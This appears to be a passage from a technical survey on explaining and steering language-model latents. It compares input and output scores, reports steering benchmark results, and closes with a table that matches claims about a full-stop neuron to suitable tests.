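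Latents in the first half of the network tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, and in the last third the pattern reversed. A latent in layer 8 that fires on the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary", rather than write about primary things. A latent in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it moderately made the model write fluent sentences about hair.

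Latents rarely had high values of both scores. The input score is high only when a latent fires on the same words that its direction promotes, so a latent with clear effects can have a low input score even if its inputs are easy to explain. For example, a latent that fires on "peanut" and promotes "butter" would have an input score of 0.

The output score helped in choosing latents to steer with, that is, to amplify so that the model's text moves towards a concept. On a standard benchmark, discarding latents with low output scores raised Arad and colleagues' average steering result from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 (an 86% gain) and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31 (21%). The two- to threefold improvement they report is relative to an earlier study's lower figures.

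More recent studies of steering agree that activations are an unreliable guide to effects. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that choosing the latents whose activations correlate best with a behaviour is suboptimal for steering towards it. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to find the best latent for each of 20 concepts among 131,072 candidates. Kimi K3, the agent with the highest overall score, chose latents that separated text about the concept from other text almost as well as reference latents chosen by experts (an average of 92.9 out of 100, compared with 98.9). In steering, its latents scored 30.3, compared with 57.8 for the reference latents.

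Some of the reference latents came from public presets for steering, which gave them an advantage on the second measure. A single case does not have this problem. For the concept "Portuguese", another agent chose a latent whose activations on Portuguese sentences were between 3.5 and 10, compared with 14.4 to 19.4 for the reference latent. The latent with weaker activations steered slightly better, scoring 88.8 against 85.0. Both latents separated Portuguese text perfectly from everything else in the test, so neither separation nor activation strength would have predicted which would steer better.

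### Which test for which claim

The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) describes tests of a unit's effect on the output as the most rigorous. They are the right tests for a claim about effects, but an explanation can fail them and still accurately describe which inputs activate the unit. The table lists claims about the full-stop neuron and the tests relevant to each.

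| Claim | Test | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The neuron fires on full stops in ordinary text. | correlation score on a large random or correctly weighted sample | whether this holds for other kinds of text |
| It fires on every full stop and on nothing else. | precision on inputs that fit the explanation, and recall on real text | how strongly it fires |
| Where the explanation is wrong about its activations, the output hardly changes. | ablation score | what the neuron does to the output |
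| The full stop itself makes it fire, rather than something that accompanies full stops. | pairs of inputs that differ only in the full stop | which earlier components produce the activation |
| The network uses it to count sentences. | interchange intervention: insert its activation from a full stop in mid-sentence and check whether the model counts one more sentence | whether other neurons carry the count too |
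| Strengthening it makes a capital letter more likely. | intervention score, or a judge who matches explanations to altered text | whether it has this effect at its normal strength |
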